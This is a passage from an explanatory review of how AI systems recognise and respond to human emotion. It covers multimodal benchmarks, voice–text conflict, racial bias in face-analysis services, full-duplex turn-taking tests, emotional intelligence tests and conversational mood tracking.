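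Their results also show how much each channel contributes. The table lists Light-MER's scores on five of the nine sets and its average over all nine.

| Test set | Sound and words | Video and words | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| MER2024 (basic emotions) | 58.30 | 56.31 | 80.04 |
| IEMOCAP (actors in a laboratory) | 52.18 | 47.38 | 61.46 |
| MELD (the television comedy *Friends*) | 53.10 | 51.51 | 57.02 |
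| CMU-MOSI (opinions on YouTube) | 80.48 | 82.39 | 80.04 |
| CMU-MOSEI (opinions on YouTube) | 79.95 | 79.36 | 77.23 |
| Average of all nine sets | 66.40 | 65.71 | 74.61 |

Using all the channels greatly improves results on MER2024 but slightly worsens them on the opinion videos, probably because a speaker who says "I loved it" has already stated their opinion in words.

Zheng and colleagues report no human scores, so their numbers are hard to interpret. A score of 57 on *Friends* would be poor if a new viewer matched the official labels 90% of the time, but respectable if the viewer matched them 60% of the time. The lower figure is plausible because annotators often disagree about emotion.

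### Gemini and people on voice and gesture

Two studies compared models with people, and their results appear to conflict. Both used the EU-Emotion Stimulus Set, in which actors portray emotions, so the correct answer is the emotion the actor portrayed. The human scores came from earlier validation of the set.

*When the Body Speaks and the Tone Echoes* (Piterman, Dery and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro, and Gemini 2.0 Flash on vocal tone and bodily gestures. Each model received each item 20 times, for a total of 9,360 responses, which implies 156 items. Gemini 2.0 Pro did not differ significantly from people on voice (*z* = 0.81, *p* = .416) but was clearly worse on gesture (*z* = −3.22, *p* = .001). The *z* value is the gap between model and people in units of its expected random error, and a gap beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely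 to be chance. The test detected no difference on voice, but that doesn't establish that the model equals people.

Piterman and colleagues note in a conference poster that the models did better on gestures than on voices. The models fell behind people on gestures because people find gestures even easier.

All three models also recognised positive emotions from gestures more accurately than negative ones, and the more advanced models did the same with voices. This pattern is a problem for a mental health service, where staff most need to notice negative emotions.

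*Not One Size Fits All* reports that Gemini 2.0 Pro matched people at reading body language, scoring 0.722 to their 0.717. These scores are corrected for chance, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect performance scores 1. The usual formula is (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of correct answers and *c* is the share expected from guessing. With four answer options, a corrected score of 0.722 would mean 79% of answers were correct.

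The difference in prompting probably explains most of the disagreement. Piterman and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions without providing examples or asking them to reason. *Not One Size Fits All* used plain questions too, but also asked the models to reason step by step before answering. The reasoning multiplied Gemini 2.0 Pro's odds of a correct answer by 3.97 and reduced its bias towards positive emotions. If the model had been right half the time without reasoning, it would have been right about 80% of the time with it. A gain of that size could easily turn a clear deficit into a tie, if the 0.722 includes the step-by-step answers. The tie is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.590 to 0.838, so the model could be noticeably worse or better than people.

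The same instruction made the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash less accurate. It multiplied the model's odds of being right by 0.40, which would lower a 50% chance to 29%, and created a blind spot for negative emotions. A version of Flash that Google designed for reasoning scored only 0.463. A result for "Gemini" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the exact version and the wording of the question.

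Google has released newer models since these tests, and independent scores for any company's models released since the summer of 2026 are hard to find. The studies show that by 2025 some models roughly matched people at reading acted voices, and perhaps acted gestures, but they don't establish an upper limit on what newer models can do.

### When the tone contradicts the words

The colleague's "I'm fine" is difficult to read because her voice conflicts with her words. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) measured how such conflicts affect a model's accuracy.

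They first placed each utterance's words and voice in the same three-dimensional space, whose axes are valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control the speaker seems). They placed the words by averaging published ratings of each one, and the voice by using a neural network trained to estimate the same three values from sound. The distance between the two points measures the mismatch. The word "fine" has a pleasant rating and a flat voice does not, so the colleague's two points would be far apart. Two people judged a sample of 180 recordings and broadly agreed with this measure, but they agreed only moderately with each other about which recordings contained a conflict.

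The researchers then gave recordings to three families of audio models, including OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5, which they accessed in June 2026. In one set, eNTERFACE'05, people read sentences written to express a particular emotion. Given the sound, the transcript and a detailed prompt, gpt-audio-1.5 identified that emotion in 94.4% of utterances where voice and words agreed and 85.1% of those where they conflicted.

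Part of that gap comes from differences in which emotions each group contained. After adjusting for this and for other differences, Jing and Laban found that a typical increase in mismatch (one standard deviation) raised the odds of an error by 25% on eNTERFACE, 20% on CMU-MOSEI and 15% on *Friends*. A 15% increase in the odds would raise an error rate of 40% to about 43%. The CMU-MOSEI effect disappears if refusals and other unusable answers count as errors, and the *Friends* effect disappears when a different network measures the voice. The other model families showed no statistically clear effect on those two datasets.

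The evidence suggests that audio models rely more on words than on tone of voice. Jing and Laban cite experiments in which Billa made voice and text contradict each other. The models followed the text far more often, even when instructed to trust the voice. Jing and Laban also cite work that found models tend to answer "neutral" when the words are uninformative. Human listeners, by contrast, often give more weight to tone.

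Results on *Friends* suggest that current models get little from the voice in ordinary dialogue. With a short prompt, gpt-audio-1.5 matched the annotators' label for 59.7% of lines when given only the transcript and 58.0% when also given the sound. With a longer prompt that explained how to resolve conflicts between the words and the voice, its accuracy was 60.6% without sound and 54.0% with it. The voice did contain useful information, since in 23.9% of the lines with a conflict it pointed to the right emotion and the words to a wrong one. Jing and Laban's example is "Oh, that's so Monica", which can be affectionate or sarcastic depending on how the actor says it.

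They argue that the models do use the voice but combine it badly with the words. Results from GLM-4-Voice support this, since adding sound to the eNTERFACE transcripts changed about a third of its answers without making it more accurate. Another of their arguments is weaker, because a mismatch did not do significantly more damage with sound than without it on *Friends* and CMU-MOSEI. They say this is the pattern we should expect if models ignored the voice.

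Conflict between words and voice need not make the task harder. Jing and Laban also trained simple classifiers on six numbers per eNTERFACE utterance, three for the words and three for the voice. These classifiers were right 85% to 96% of the time and did better when the words and voice conflicted. A system trained on labelled examples can learn what a combination such as pleasant words in a flat voice usually means. The classifiers had such examples, while the language models had only their instructions.

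Adding the preceding dialogue helped a little, raising the accuracy of gpt-audio-1.5 with sound from 52.3% to 56.5% on a balanced sample of 704 lines from *Friends*. The annotators had seen the whole conversation when they chose the labels. The usual test gives the model only one line at a time, so it has to match their labels with less information.

### Errors by race and culture

An average score can hide errors that affect one group more than another. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue ran photographs of 400 professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Both attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players who were smiling to the same degree. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when their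 expressions were ambiguous, but that gap disappeared as the smiles widened.

Rhue had no record of what the players felt, so she could not count wrong answers. Instead, she compared players with similar smiles and checked whether their ratings differed by race. These players could still differ in some other movement, such as a lowered brow, but that would explain the Face++ results only if the movement differed consistently by race.

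Today's multimodal models, which are newer than those services, still have racial gaps in accuracy, though the gaps seem smaller. In 2026 tests on AI-generated faces, accuracy differed between racial groups by 3.9 percentage points for leading commercial models and by 4.8 to 9.4 points for smaller models running on a local computer. With generated faces, researchers can vary race while keeping the intended expression the same, but the image generator may itself draw anger differently on different faces.

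A system can be equally accurate for two groups and still have the problem Rhue found. Suppose it labels 90 of 100 neutral faces correctly in each group, but calls the other ten "happy" in one group and "angry" in the other. Only the second group has faces mislabeled as angry, so an audit needs to count each kind of mistake separately.

Cultural error is harder to measure with the existing test sets. Light-MER scored 89.05 and 87.74 on two sets of Mandarin videos, and 80.04 and 77.23 on the two English sets of YouTube opinion videos, under the same scoring rule. The sets also differ in their clips and in how people labelled them, so the gap does not show that Mandarin speakers are easier to read. All nine sets are in Chinese or English, so the average does not measure how well the system would do with speakers of Portuguese or Yoruba. A fair test would also need annotators who know the speaker's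 culture. If outsiders mistake a polite smile for happiness when they label a clip, a system that makes the same mistake will be scored as correct.

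## Can systems take part in nonverbal exchange?

A system could label every recorded clip correctly and still be a poor conversation partner. After the colleague says "I'm fine", she might say what is wrong if a friend stays quiet for a second and keeps looking at her, but she probably won't if the friend starts talking at once. A test on clips can't measure how a system's response affects the other person, because a clip plays the same way whatever the system does.

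### What people do

People in conversation take turns holding "the floor", the linguists' term for the right to speak. Listeners help by nodding or by making backchannels, sounds such as "mhm" that show attention without claiming the floor. A speaker who stops mid-sentence, looks away and raises her head is often still thinking, so a good listener waits. People also point or glance at things to show what they mean, and they repair misunderstandings, sometimes with only a puzzled look that prompts the speaker to explain again.

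*TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) recorded 106 voice actors talking in pairs for about 30 hours, in six styles ranging from storytelling to argument. When interruptions are excluded, the next speaker typically started 151 milliseconds before the previous one had finished. To start that early, a listener has to predict the end of the turn from the words and the tone rather than wait for silence.

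Silence is a poor signal that a speaker has finished. The median gap between speakers was 0.38 seconds, but the median pause within one person's turn was 0.51 seconds. A machine that replied after half a second of silence would interrupt about half of those pauses and still reply more slowly than people usually do.

### Waiting for silence, or not

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three generations of voice system. The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models, one to transcribe the user's speech, one to write a reply and one to read it aloud. The chain was slow and could lose information between models. Advanced Voice Mode handled sound within a single model, but it still waited for the user to stop speaking. It treated silence as the end of a turn, so a short pause could trigger a reply.

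GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, processes incoming sound while it produces its own. Engineers call this full-duplex. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* compares it to a telephone and older systems to a walkie-talkie. Many times a second, the model selects whether to speak, stay silent, pause or interrupt. It can say "mhmm" while the user is talking, and it passes hard questions to a larger model while continuing the conversation.

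*Interaction Models* explains the timing of a similar model built by the AI company Thinking Machines. The model takes in sound and video and generates output in slices of 200 milliseconds. If the colleague says "I'm fine, it's just" and stops, a turn-based system times the silence and then replies. The Thinking Machines model can start speaking or stay quiet in each slice, and if she resumes, it receives her voice in the next slice and can stop.

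### Taking the turn, and leaving it alone

Many developers test their systems on Full-Duplex-Bench, which plays user audio to a model and records whether the model takes the turn. The model should take the turn when the user has finished or interrupts, but not when the user merely pauses. According to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), a run includes 353 pauses, 200 interruptions, 119 ends of turns and 55 backchannels.

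These scores have to be read together, since a model that always talks will do well on half of them. *D2* (2026) describes a way to convert turn-based models into full-duplex ones. The converted model replied after 99.2% of finished turns, in about half a second, but stayed silent in only 21.3% of the pauses in synthetic recordings. Another model, BayLing-Duplex, stayed silent in 72.2% of the pauses, but replied after fewer finished turns (85.7%) and took more than five seconds.

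Jiang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested 14 systems on their recordings in June 2026. They tested complete conversational models, such as Gemini 3.1 Live and Moshi (an open full-duplex model from 2024), by playing one speaker's track and having the model respond in place of the other speaker. They counted a reply if it began within three seconds of the end of the turn.

| System | Ends of turns caught | Pauses mistaken for ends | Median delay |
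|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime, silence only | 95.5% | 52.5% | 0.28 s |
| OpenAI Realtime, silence and wording | 30.3% | 1.8% | 0.79 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1.23 s |
| Moshi | 23.3% | 4.4% | 0.70 s |
| VAP | 84.5% | 5.5% | 0.37 s |

VAP (voice activity projection) did best, but it is only a component that predicts who will be speaking over the next moments. It produces no reply, so its delay isn't comparable with those of Gemini and Moshi, which include the time needed to generate speech. The researchers also trained predictors on similar recordings where they could, but tested commercial systems as sold. No system that kept false alarms low came close to matching the human habit of starting early.

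Interruptions are harder still, because at first they sound like backchannels. "Yeah" may be a sign of attention or the start of "Yeah, but". OpenAI's silence-only setting treated 46% of backchannels and stray noises as interruptions. VAP waited about a second, then caught 94.5% of real interruptions and raised false alarms on 10.7% of the other sounds. The wait may do little harm, since human speakers who yield to an interruption keep talking for a median of 1.48 seconds first. Every system tested raised more false alarms in casual chat than in argument, which is a problem for companies selling voice assistants that people can chat with.

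Those tests came a month before GPT-Live. Thinking Machines reports that its model scored 77.8 on a later version of Full-Duplex-Bench, which adds background speech and remarks addressed to someone else, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored at most 54.3 and GPT-Realtime-2 at most 47.8. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports a gain of 30 percentage points over GPT-Realtime-2.1 on the benchmark. Each company tested its own model, but the gains are large and two competitors found them separately, so full-duplex design probably helps.

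Benchmarks also differ in what they count. *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) classifies any separate utterance of 0.8 seconds or less as a backchannel and gives a model credit for talking through it, so a model that stops for a quick "Wait!" loses marks. The benchmark covers Japanese as well as English. The Japanese models tested were worse at telling a pause from the end of a turn, but they were different models from the English ones, so the language may not be the reason.

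### Adding a camera

A camera should help with pauses, because it can show that a silent speaker is looking away to think. In *VideoFDB*, Mazumdar, Park and colleagues streamed 237 clips from real video calls to seven models. Each clip centred on a nonverbal event, such as a pause with averted gaze. A language model then scored transcripts of the replies out of 5. The human reference scored 4.20, the best model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, scored 3.40, and the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 3.17.

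The researchers then withheld the video, and none of the seven models did worse overall. MiniCPM-o's score rose slightly, to 3.44. One reason the video didn't help is that such models typically receive one frame per second, so they can miss a nod or a glance that falls between frames. But raising MiniCPM-o's rate above two frames per second lowered its fluency score from 3.55 to 2.33. Mini-Omni2 described the user's appearance in 87% of the clips instead of conversing, while gpt-realtime-mini gave almost the same replies with and without video.

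VITA-1.5 scored poorly (1.76) despite replying quickly, after a median of 0.4 seconds compared with 1.4 seconds for the people. The people were probably slower because many of these moments call for waiting.

According to Thinking Machines, a more basic obstacle is that commercial voice systems detect turns from sound alone, so nothing they see can prompt them to speak. A system asked to count push-ups might agree and then stay silent. It also wouldn't correct a wrong answer if the user silently shook his head. Thinking Machines tested its own model on counting exercises aloud and on saying "start" and "stop" as an action began and ended, and says that no existing model could meaningfully do such tasks. GPT-Live launched without video support.

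A system can count push-ups by noticing events, without understanding the person doing them. VideoFDB comes closer to requiring that understanding, though it treats gaze mainly as a signal about the conversation. Following someone's gaze to an object is a separate skill, which a robot would need if its user glanced at a cup and said "that one". Reading a wordless scene requires still more. Someone who walks in on two silent people may see from their posture and distance that they have just quarrelled, and a model's good score on pauses is not evidence that it could do the same.

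### Faces and bodies that respond

An animated face lets a system nod, but most such faces are driven by the system's own speech, so they don't react while the user is talking, which is when a listener should nod. Mazumdar and colleagues connected Gemini 2.5 Flash to two avatars of this kind and scored how appropriate their nonverbal cues were. The avatars scored between 1.13 and 1.71, and real people scored 3.18. A score of 3.18 is low for real people, so the scale may be harsh or the judge unreliable, but the gap is still wide.

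The Brighter Side of News' *New webcam-based AI system reads and responds to human facial expressions* describes a system that Abdallah Hussein Sham developed in his doctoral project at Tallinn University. The system uses a webcam to analyse the user's face, estimates a reaction and animates a character's face to show it. Action units, which represent individual muscle movements, worked better than labels such as "happy" because they gave finer and steadier control. They also let the character return a smile without the system inferring any feeling.

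The researchers filmed 60 people reacting to videos of changing faces. They asked participants to imagine that the person on screen was a best friend, a colleague, a stranger, someone they hated or someone they feared. Most said their reactions felt natural, though some found real encounters easier or more expressive. The person in the video could not react to them, so the dataset contains no two-way exchanges.

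Three programs for analysing expressions disagreed about what emotion the recorded reactions showed. Only 16 people judged how natural the finished character looked. The team also found that recognition models were less accurate on racial groups missing from their training images. According to the university, diverse training data removed the gap, but one of the project's studies claims only that such data can reduce it.

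Costea, Marcu and colleagues (2026), in *Non-verbal Real-time Human-AI Interaction in Constrained Robotic Environments*, represent a person's whole body as 17 points, such as the shoulders and knees. From two seconds of movement, their software assigns an emotion label and predicts the next second of movement, fast enough to run on a small computer inside a robot. The three labels are all positive: "enthusiastic", "laughing" and "happy to see you".

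The four versions of the system chose the right label 92% to 100% of the time on film of real people, but these scores are probably inflated. The researchers cut 437 clips into 6,992 overlapping segments, each starting one frame after the last, before dividing them into training and test sets. If they divided them at random, most test segments were nearly identical to something in the training set. Accuracy fell to between 28% and 63% on AI-generated videos, where guessing would give 33%. The system's forecast also only continues the observed person's own movement, so a robot might use it to anticipate a handshake but would need some other way to work out how to respond. The researchers have not yet tried the system with live users.

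Generated movement is often hard to read, at least when there are many emotions to choose from. In *Generative Learning as a Tool to Improve Perception of Emotional Body Motion Expressions*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on performances by 49 Japanese actors and used it to generate movements for 13 emotions. Japanese raters identified the intended emotion only 24.91% of the time, though this is about three times the rate expected from guessing.

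Chhatre, Guarese and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Generative Models for Emotional 3D Animation Generation in VR*, had 48 people interact with a virtual character through headsets. Three generative methods animated the character from speech, and a fourth method copied the movements of a filmed actor. Participants gave the character a prompt, such as "Past accomplishment", watched it answer and rated it on five-point scales. Median ratings for realism, enjoyment and the quality of the interaction were only 2 or 3 for every method. The copied movements rated little better than the generated ones, so some of the low ratings were probably due to the character's appearance or the set-up rather than the generated movement. The face copied from the actor looked more natural overall, but in direct comparisons the only clear difference was with the generative method EMAGE.

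Participants recognised the happy character as highly aroused 61% of the time and the neutral one as moderately aroused 79% of the time. The words may have helped them, because the happy character always described an achievement and the neutral one always described relaxing in a garden. The comparison between the three generative methods is more informative because they all used the same scripts. The method that modelled emotion explicitly conveyed high arousal to 71% of participants, compared with about 56% for the other two.

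### When the other person can react

The character in the headset had its speech and gestures prepared in advance, so it would not have changed if a participant frowned. In speech benchmarks, the system responds live, but the person's side is a recording of a conversation with someone else, so it stays the same whatever the system says. Fukuda and colleagues warn that this mismatch can distort a model's timing. Some tests use an automated examiner that adapts to each reply, but every system then has a different conversation, which makes the systems hard to compare.

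This limitation affects repair most. Full-Duplex-Bench includes requests in which speakers correct themselves, as in "a table for four, no, five". Thinking Machines reports that its model, with help from a second model in the background, carried out 68% of such requests correctly, compared with 58% for the best competitor it tested. In these requests, the speaker notices the mistake and says so. When the system misunderstands, it has to detect a hesitation or a puzzled face, but a recorded speaker can't react to the system's mistake.

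OpenAI did use live people, who held matched conversations of five to ten minutes with GPT-Live and with Advanced Voice Mode, and strongly preferred GPT-Live for its turn-taking and flow. Advanced Voice Mode is OpenAI's own older product, so the test didn't compare GPT-Live with a human partner. Speak, which offers language lessons, told OpenAI that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than its earlier systems. That would help someone searching for a word in a foreign language, but a system can also interrupt less by waiting longer to speak, and the figure doesn't include how long learners waited for an answer.

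These conversations are also between one person and one machine, and the TurnBench recordings are of two English speakers in separate studio booths. In a meeting or at a family dinner, people often settle who speaks next with a glance, and a system that can't follow glances would be unable to detect whether a question was meant for it.

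## Can language models work out feelings from a described situation?

A system that can't follow a glance across a dinner table might still work out people's feelings from a written description of the scene. The description can include things a camera might miss, such as what happened earlier and what the people wanted. Suppose a model is told that a woman's manager turned down her proposal an hour ago. She is probably disappointed if she had worked on it for months, but she may be relieved if she wrote it only because someone made her.

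A person judges how an event affects their goals, whether they expected it, who caused it and how much control they have. Psychologists call this process appraisal, and the emotion the person feels depends on these judgments.

### One event, four emotions

Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) built a test around this idea in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*. In one of their stories, a high school student named Amy has applied to a local state college and a private liberal arts college. If the private college accepts her and the state college rejects her, the theory predicts her emotion from which college she wanted and whether she thinks applicants can influence the decision.

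| | She thinks she can influence the decision | She thinks it is mostly random |
|---|---|---|
| She wanted the private college | joyful | grateful |
| She wanted the state college | frustrated | disappointed |

Amy, who wanted to attend the state college and thinks admissions are mostly random, is disappointed by her admissions letters. Changing only the college she wanted makes her grateful, even though the letters are the same. Changing only her belief about admissions makes her frustrated. A reader who had only learned to associate "rejected" with sadness would give the same answer for all four combinations of preference and belief. A friend who knows the results and sees that Amy is disappointed can also work backwards to infer which college she wanted.

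Gandhi and colleagues had a language model write 20 background stories and used them to make 1,280 questions, half with a picture of the character's face. They put the questions to 567 people and to GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and scored each model by how often it gave the answer most people gave. On text-only stories, Claude chose the majority's emotion from four options 62% of the time, while an individual person agreed with the majority of the others 64% of the time. Claude agreed with the majority more often than individuals did about whether a character felt in control (87% against 73%), and less often about whether the outcome was safe for the character (61% against 70%). Asking the models to reason step by step raised their agreement with people by about 7 percentage points on average.

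Beating individuals at this task is less impressive than it sounds. People interpret Amy's story through their own experience, whereas a model trained on the writing of millions of people ought to be good at giving the typical answer.

*Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) found that all the models it tested, including OpenAI's o3, connected particular emotions with whether an event helped or hindered a person's goals. The models were much less reliable about accountability, meaning who was responsible for the event. Llama 3's ratings of accountability did not differ significantly between emotions. This gap is serious because responsibility is a large part of what separates anger at someone else from guilt.

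### Five tests made for people

Psychologists measure emotional intelligence, or skill at recognising, understanding and managing emotions, with tests that have right and wrong answers. In an example from the University of Geneva's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is being praised for it. The test-taker must choose Michael's most effective reaction: arguing with the colleague, talking to his superior (the right answer), silently resenting the colleague, or stealing an idea back.

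Michael is fictional, so nobody can check how his talk with his superior went. The item has the same form as those in the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), for which experts provided the right answers. A correct answer shows that the test-taker agrees with the experts about what usually works.

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five tests of this general kind to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies. The weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 76%.

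| Test and task | Source of the right answers | Guessing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU: name a character's likely emotion | Appraisal theory | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends: name a character's two emotions | Typical cues for each emotion | 20% | 67% | 85% |
| STEM: choose a character's most effective action | Experts | 25% | 52% | 78% |
| GECo Management: choose what you would do about someone else's emotion at work | Conflict management theory | 20% | 45% | 75% |
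| GECo Regulation: choose what you would think when upset at work | Theory of helpful and harmful coping | 50% | 56% | 86% |

Only STEU and GEMOK-Blends directly test whether someone can work out what a character feels, and models outscored people by 18 percentage points on each. Their largest leads, of 30 points, came on the two GECo tests, which ask people what they themselves would think or do. An employee who knows that brooding is unhelpful but truthfully answers that she would brood loses marks. Models have no working life to report on, and Schlegel and colleagues say the models were told to choose the correct option. The GECo gaps are therefore poor evidence that models understand emotions better than people do.

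The human averages also depend on who took the tests. Four of the five came from university students, or from students and staff. When Schlegel and colleagues later gave the GECo Management test to people recruited online, the average was 54%, compared with the earlier 45%. Against that higher average, the models would still lead by 21 points, down from 30.

### Tests written by a model

In the second part of the study, ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests, including the right answers. It wrote each one in the same conversation where it had just taken the original test and the researchers had corrected its mistakes, so it had plenty of examples to follow. To check that it had not just reworded them, the researchers had 434 people compare the new scenarios with the old ones. In 88% of cases, a new scenario did not closely resemble any original.

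A further 467 people each took one of the original tests and its new counterpart. People who did well on one tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.46 (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match). This suggests that the two versions measure something similar, but is far from showing that they are interchangeable. However, short tests give noisy scores, which would weaken the correlation even between two good versions.

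The researchers also tested whether the versions were statistically equivalent. They decided in advance the largest difference they would count as negligible, then checked whether the data could rule out anything larger. The data could do so for difficulty, with people scoring 62% on the originals and 63% on the new tests, but not for six other properties.

| Property | Original tests | New tests |
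|---|---|---|
| Clarity, rated from 0 to 100 | 81.0 | 82.1 |
| Realism, rated from 0 to 100 | 79.6 | 80.8 |
| Variety (number of piles people sorted the scenarios into) | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| Consistency (average correlation of an item with the rest of its test) | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Correlation with a vocabulary test | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Correlation with another emotional intelligence test | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Failing an equivalence test doesn't prove that two things differ. The differences here are all small, and the whole range of plausible differences in clarity fell within the limits the researchers had set. But Schlegel claimed more than these results support when she told the University of Geneva that the new tests were "as reliable, clear and realistic as the original tests".

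Difficulty, the one property that passed, matched only on average, because large differences between individual tests cancelled out. People scored 69% on a short version of the STEM and 93% on ChatGPT-4's replacement, which was too easy to separate good test-takers from poor ones. On GEMOK-Blends, they scored 68% on the original and 47% on ChatGPT-4's version, and on several of the new items only a few people chose the answer ChatGPT-4 had marked as correct. Those items may be hard, or ChatGPT-4 may have got its own answers wrong.

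### What a high score is evidence of

For people, a high score is evidence of how well they deal with others outside the test. Schlegel and colleagues cite research in which people who knew more about emotions came across as warmer and more competent during conflicts at work. The same link may not hold for a model, which might score well for other reasons.

The multiple-choice format is one of those reasons. A test-taker can reject "steal an idea back" without understanding Michael, and real situations don't come with four options. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but they cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT-3.5 had to describe characters' feelings in its own words and still scored above the human average. The new scenarios that ChatGPT-4 wrote are further evidence that models can do more than pick from a list. The format probably helps the models, but it can't account for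 all of their success.

Another possibility is that the answers were in the models' training data. The full item lists for the STEM, STEU and GEMOK-Blends are online. The models scored highest on GECo Regulation, whose items are under copyright, but copyrighted text can still end up in training data, and the test is easy for anyone who knows which coping strategies psychologists recommend. Better evidence against memorisation is that the models more often got an item right when more people did (the correlation was again 0.46). Memorised answers would give no reason for models and people to miss the same questions. Models also did well on Gandhi and colleagues' questions, which were new.

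The answers scored as correct may also be wrong, or right only in some places. The five tests come from Australia and Switzerland, and in some workplaces an employee who went to the boss about a colleague would look disloyal. Answers derived from theory are no more reliable. For one set of stories, Gandhi and colleagues used theory to predict emotions from whether an outcome was safe and whether the character expected it. The prediction matched people's answers only 41% of the time, although individuals agreed with the majority 69% of the time. Gandhi and colleagues used the majority's answer instead, but under that method a reader who correctly understands an unusual person loses marks.

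*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 480 expert-written items in both Chinese and English. All nine scored higher in Chinese than in English on the questions with set answers. The two best in Chinese were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from American companies, ahead of five Chinese models. So the models' knowledge of emotional situations extends beyond Western settings, though this evidence covers only one other language, and a very well-documented one.

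### What the person actually felt

An objection that is harder to answer is that all these tests use fictional people. The researchers, the experts or the majority decide what Amy and Michael feel. To test whether a model can work out a real person's feelings, researchers need people who report their own.

Tak and Gratch (2024), in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, first tested GPT-4 on 200 short stories that other researchers had written to evoke particular emotions. GPT-4's ratings correlated with readers' average ratings at 0.96 for how pleasant the character's feeling was, but only 0.67 for surprise. They then used descriptions of events that both the writers and outside readers had labelled for emotion. GPT-4's answers were closer to the readers' judgments than to what the writers said they had felt. Tak and Gratch conclude that GPT-4's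 answers reflect the standpoint of an average observer, which they think is better suited to writing stories than to providing therapy.

In the social media study by Li and colleagues, models were somewhat better than strangers at guessing how writers had labelled their own posts because the models named more emotions. On average across emotions, the models found 50% of the writers' labels, while strangers with a similar background found 29%. But only 38% of the labels that the models chose were right, the same as for those strangers. For grief, sadness and curiosity, people who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did as well as the models or better.

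Results are similar when a model has only the transcript of a spoken monologue. El-Tawil and colleagues had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B estimate how speakers had rated their own feelings. The model had some success estimating whether a speaker felt good or bad (valence), scoring 0.34 out of 1, but almost none estimating how worked up they were (arousal), scoring 0.04.

### Longer conversations

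A conversation should make the task easier, since the person can explain what happened and correct a wrong guess. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) collected 200 conversations between people and language models on topics such as money, politics and friends. As they talked, participants could mark when their mood shifted and describe it by choosing from 20 words, such as "nervous". Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the conversations turn by turn and tried to predict those labels.

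The models did badly at predicting the moods participants marked, with F1 scores between 0.11 and 0.14 out of 1. Giving partial credit for near misses, such as "jittery" for "nervous", raised the range only to between 0.23 and 0.28. The low scores are partly due to the task. Marking a mood was optional, so a model had to predict when a participant would mark one as well as what they felt, and a human reader might struggle too. Even so, a score of 80% on a test of emotional intelligence doesn't show how well a model will follow a particular person's mood.

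With partial credit, the models scored 0.20 in conversations that left people in a worse mood and 0.29 in those that left people in a better one. They also scored lower for participants with a mental health diagnosis (0.20) than for those without one (0.31). These lower-scoring cases are where a mistake could matter most. All eleven models did worse for participants with a diagnosis, but the study had only eleven participants, five of them with a diagnosis, so this gap may reflect the habits of a few individuals. Lubrano and colleagues suggest that the list of mood words may suit people with a diagnosis less well.

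Giving the models each participant's psychological profile and mood before the conversation did not improve most models' overall scores. The models tracked feelings best in the middle third of a conversation, rather than improving steadily as it went on.

Participants also compared three possible replies to each of their messages, one of which they had written themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at predicting which of two replies a participant would prefer, but it was right only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five of the eleven models had a slight tendency to rank the replies in the wrong order. The task is difficult for humans too: in a small trial on seven of the conversations, three people scored between 50% and 72%.

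Doing well on one of these tasks did not reliably predict doing well on another. The two Opus models were best at predicting which replies people preferred, but worst at yes-or-no questions about how a participant wanted the model to behave. Lv and colleagues found an even larger gap with GPT-5, which came second of their nine models on the questions with set answers, in both languages. When they compared the models' replies in emotional conversations, GPT-5 came last in Chinese and eighth in English. Excluding draws, it won only 1.4% of its English comparisons with Kimi K2, which had scored lower on the questions.

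In one of the Chinese scenarios, for example, a woman prepares a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary, and her husband comes home late without a gift. She mentions that he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication techniques and a list of options. Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, stated what she had only implied, that he could remember someone else's occasion but forgot hers.

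Unstated feelings were also difficult for every model in the questions with set answers. GPT-5 identified the emotion in 60% of the English items when it was apparent but in 32% when the person was hiding it, and no model did better than 38% on the hidden emotions. In one item, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as "immature" without explaining why, and the junior colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models answered that the junior colleague felt aggrieved. The experts' answer was aversion or dissatisfaction, so the models had mistaken restrained resistance for hurt. The two feelings are close, and a person in that position might well have both, but they call for different replies.

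## Must a system have feelings or a body to model them?

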